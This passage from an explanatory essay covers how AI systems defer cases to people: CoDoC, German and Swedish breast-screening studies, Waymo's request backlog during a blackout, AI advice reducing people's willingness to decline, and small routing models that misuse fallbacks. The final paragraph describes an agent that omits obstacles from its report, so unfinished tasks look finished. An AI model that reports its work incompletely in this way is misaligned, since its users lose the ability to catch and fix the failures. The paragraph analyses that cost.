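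The person now handles 200 cases instead of 1,000, and a hospital might accept six more errors in exchange. It could also spend some of the saved time on the deferred cases. If a second reader corrected 10 of the 40 errors there, the total would fall to 46, below the person's original 50.

All of this assumes that people judge a deferred case just as they would have without the model. A long queue, a visible suggestion from the model or a lack of practice could each change their judgment.

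### A deferral rule tested on past scans

CoDoC is a deferral rule that developers can add to a finished diagnostic model without retraining it. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022; a version appeared in Nature Medicine in 2023). They fit the rule to past cases, using the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. They estimate whether the clinician or the model does better at each level of the score, with a chosen weight for missed disease against false alarms. The rule defers where the clinician does better. It therefore accounts for the clinician's skill, but the score is the only information it uses about a new case.

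Few of the past cases involve disease, so many thresholds can fit them equally well. Dvijotham and colleagues smooth their estimates to avoid choosing one arbitrarily. Smoothing helped when they had fewer than about 1,000 cases to fit the rule and made almost no difference with large collections.

The largest mammography test used scans of 25,856 women from two English screening centres. Of these women, 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, with a third opinion if necessary.

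| Who decides | Women with cancer correctly identified | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

With the setting that reduces false alarms, CoDoC did better than either the readers or the model on both measures. It would have lowered the number of women recalled for further tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000, and human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The model's score evidently helped separate the cases the model should handle from those the readers should.

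In a second test, Dvijotham and colleagues found that the same method helped three of five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. They used data from 23,954 people in Dhaka. For those three systems, deferring to a radiologist on about one case in three or four raised the share of people correctly cleared by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points. The method did not improve results for the two strongest systems.

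To find out whether a better rule could have helped those two, the researchers gave theirs an unfair advantage by fitting it to the test answers and letting it defer in up to ten separate ranges of the score. It still did hardly better than the systems alone, so radiologists must have had little or no advantage over the systems at any level of the score. They may well have been right on some X-rays that the systems got wrong, but the score didn't distinguish those X-rays from the rest. A rule that also looked at the image might do better.

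These tests are retrospective. The clinicians had given their opinions before CoDoC existed, so none knew that a model had deferred a case or spent a day reading only scans on which a model was uncertain. The results are good evidence that a confidence score can sort past cases between a model and a clinician, but they can't show how clinicians would perform in the new arrangement. The threshold may also need adjusting in live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system ran at 12 British sites without affecting care, it needed a new threshold because the data had shifted.

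### Breast screening in Germany and Sweden

PRAIM followed 461,818 women in Germany's breast screening programme between 2021 and 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The AI software compares each scan's suspicion score with two thresholds. It tags the least suspicious scans, 57% of the total, as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it activates a "safety net", an alert that appears only if a radiologist has already judged the scan unsuspicious. It makes no call on the remaining scans, about 42%. Two radiologists still read every scan, so the tags could guide their attention but not replace them.

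Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. A good part of the increase in cancers found came from the safety net, which alerted radiologists to 2,233 scans they had dismissed. They changed their minds about 1,077 of these and found 204 cancers, or 12% of all the cancers in the group.

These figures depend on a statistical adjustment, because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it for scans tagged normal and switched to another program for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues weighted the scans to correct for this. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000.

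The normal tag is the study's closest equivalent to a confident answer. Radiologists who used the software found cancer in 20 of 154,891 scans with this tag, or 13 per 100,000. Where neither radiologist used it, they found cancer in 25 of 107,164 such scans, or 23 per 100,000. The tag may have made readers less careful, since they spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on scans without a tag. But the numbers of cancers are small, and radiologists may have chosen to read the less suspicious scans with the software.

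Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody read the scans tagged normal, the reading workload would fall by 57% and the detection rate would still be 16.7% higher than without the software. But the calculation counts only cancers found at screening, so if a radiologist overlooked a cancer in a scan tagged normal, the tag counts as correct. Finding those errors requires following the women for several years.

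The MASAI trial in Sweden did this, and it also assigned women to the two groups at random. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the cancers found at screening. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without the software.

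*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening or within two years. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With the software | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
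| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Cancers found at screening, as a share of all cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore showed that the new arrangement did not raise the rate by more than the trial's 20% margin, but it did not show that the arrangement prevents interval cancers. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial also didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm).

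MASAI provides the strongest evidence of these studies about a whole system, but only indirect evidence about confidence signals. The software never decided a case alone, so its coverage in the selective prediction sense was zero. Its score also measured suspicion of cancer rather than uncertainty. A scan with an obvious tumour gets a 10, although the software is unlikely to be wrong about it.

The trial also can't separate the effect of routing from that of the software's other help. Radiologists could see the score from the start, and after reading a scan they turned on marks highlighting suspicious areas. Removing the second reader from more than 90% of scans would not by itself increase the number of cancers found. The 76 extra cancers therefore probably came from the scores and marks, while the routing saved the time.

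Radiologists also recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women whose scans the software put in an extra-high-risk group, although the trial's instructions were to recall all of them except where the finding was an obvious false alarm. Recalling the other 400 would have raised the total number of recalls by more than a third. A system's safety can thus depend on the continued skill of the people who review its cases, and using the system may erode that skill. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before they began using it routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. A single before-and-after study can't establish that using AI caused the decline.

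### Deferrals that arrive together

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights at major junctions. Waymo driverless taxis stopped mid-ride, and videos showed several sitting in the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the San Francisco power cut, so this rule was not the main problem. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before it proceeds. The power cut caused a surge in these requests, which created a backlog, and the slow responses added to the congestion. This is Waymo's own account, and the company attributes the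 gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of dark lights, in a passage quoted in eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*.

Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each with a 1% chance of asking for help in any minute, and 12 operators who take 30 seconds per request. The operators can handle 24 requests a minute. About 10 arrive, and if the cars ask independently, the number almost never exceeds 24. Now suppose a power cut makes every car ask once within the same ten minutes. The operators answer 240 requests in that time, which leaves 760 cars waiting, the last of them for about another half an hour.

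Average coverage doesn't reveal this danger. A system that defers 1% of cases every minute has the same average coverage as one that defers every case for one minute in every hundred. The two can have identical risk-coverage curves, but only the second can overwhelm its operators. Distribution shift makes such clusters likely, because whatever makes one case unfamiliar often affects many others at once. A hospital's new scanner could make every image look unusual on the same morning. In San Francisco, the event that caused the requests also kept the police busy directing traffic by hand.

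A default action that is safe for one car may not be safe for a hundred. If many taxis stop and wait at the same time, they can block a city's main roads. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. Freeing one car might then require moving another first, which is hard for remote staff if their system treats each car separately.

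As the power cut went on, Waymo had its cars pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reported that the company later began updating its software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. With this information, the cars should need to request confirmation at dark traffic lights less often. Whether this makes them safer depends on how often those confirmations prevented mistakes.

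The fallback's error rate can rise with the number of deferred cases. In the example at the start of this section, suppose a surge doubles the deferred cases from 200 to 400 per 1,000, and the person handling them is now rushed and gets 25% wrong. That person alone then makes 100 errors per 1,000 cases. Lowering the threshold during the surge could be safer, as long as the model is more accurate on the extra cases than the rushed person would be.

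### When people see a model's answer

A person who takes over a case may also need to say "I don't know" and, for example, order another test or ask a colleague. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on how AI advice affects that willingness. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice couldn't count as sensible reliance on an accurate tool.

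In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. In Study 4, where the AI's advice appeared automatically, the rate fell from 35% to 1%. In another experiment, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The average was 30 without AI and 76 with it, although the people with AI gave far fewer right answers.

Three of the experiments paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and gave nothing for declining. This is Chow's scheme with a penalty of 1, so answering earns money on average only when the chance of being right is above one half. The table shows results from the experiment that reminded people of the payments before every question. The shares of wrong answers and the average payments are calculated from the published figures.

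| | No AI | AI available on request |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 27% | 16% |
| Wrong | 32% | 76% |
| Declined | 41% | 8% |
| Average payment per question | −0.5 cents | −6 cents |

The payments made people somewhat more careful. Among participants with access to AI, those who could lose money asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those who couldn't, and they declined to answer more often. They still declined far less often than people without AI.

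The experiments didn't involve deferred cases. Participants received confident advice with no warning that the model was unsure, and they were answering film trivia rather than working in their own field. It is also unknown whether people stop declining to answer to the same extent when the advice is usually right. Even so, the results are a reason to be cautious about showing people the model's tentative answer with a deferred case. Deferral selects the cases on which the model is most likely to be wrong, so its advice on them will be worse than usual.

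Telling people that the model has deferred might make them more careful, or it might lead them to expect a problem where there is none. CoDoC's historical readings can't show which. In PRAIM and MASAI, radiologists knew the software's tag or score, but neither study varied that information while keeping the scans and routing the same. To measure the effect, researchers could give the same deferred cases to three comparable groups of readers, telling the first nothing, the second that the model had deferred, and the third both that it had deferred and its tentative answer.

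Studies of doctors suggest that people can rely on AI too much or too little. Sánchez's review found that readers' accuracy fell sharply when AI suggestions were wrong, although this evidence comes from small or non-randomised studies. In the review's only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access apparently made too little use of good advice. One practical precaution from the two screening studies is to have the radiologist look at the scan before the software marks anything on it.

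### Models that don't use their fallback

In many automated systems, the fallback is one of several options a model has to choose from. Software that sorts customer requests, for example, may offer a few specialised services and an option called "Other" that leads to general support. *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four small language models built for such choices, each with about 4 billion parameters.

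Each request offered fifteen specific categories and one fallback. The researchers paired every text with two lists of categories, one that included the right category and one that replaced it with a wrong one, so that the fallback became correct. They also described the fallback in two equivalent ways, by naming the categories it covered or by saying it covered everything not listed elsewhere. A reliable model should get all four combinations right.

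The question "How far is it from Denver to Aspen?" belongs in the distance category, and the model Intern chose that category when it was available. When the researchers replaced it with the mountain category, Intern chose the fallback under the first description and "mountain" under the second.

Across the four models and three datasets, the share of texts with all four answers right ranged from 18% to 81%. One analysis used only questions from one dataset that Intern had classified correctly in a separate test. With the fallback defined as everything not listed, Intern was right 97.9% of the time when the correct category was listed and 23.1% of the time when it should have chosen the fallback. Missing knowledge can't fully explain these errors. Another model, JevK5, was told the correct category and always chose it when it was listed. When it wasn't listed, JevK5 chose the fallback 71%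 of the time under one description of the fallback and 15% under the other.

Another test asked models to apply a rule close to the deferral rule. They received estimates of how well a fast model and a slower one would perform, along with the cost of using the slower one, and had to defer to the slower model only if the gain exceeded the weighted cost. Each case appeared with two weights, which called for opposite decisions. None of the four models got both decisions right in any case, and two never deferred. When given the calculated value of each option, two of the models got both right in every case.

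Developers can avoid some of these failures by moving the decision into ordinary code. When Intern named only the category and a fixed table then selected the option, the share of texts it handled correctly both with and without the right category on the list rose from 21% to 66%. Setting a threshold on Intern's score for the fallback raised correct use of the fallback from 23% to 76%, but also raised unnecessary use from 1% to 21%. These are small models for routing requests, and general-purpose agents may follow such rules much better. But the effect of wording is easy to test for, and a developer who tries only one description of the fallback could miss it.

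A general-purpose agent often hands over by telling its user what it couldn't do. If it doesn't mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, a task that should have gone to a person looks finished. Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 tasks correctly and gets stuck on the other ten, and its user can solve nine out of ten problems that it reports. If the agent reports all ten, one task fails on average. If it leaves out three, those three fail along with an average of 0.7 of the other seven, so 3.7 tasks fail instead of one, although the agent is just as capable.
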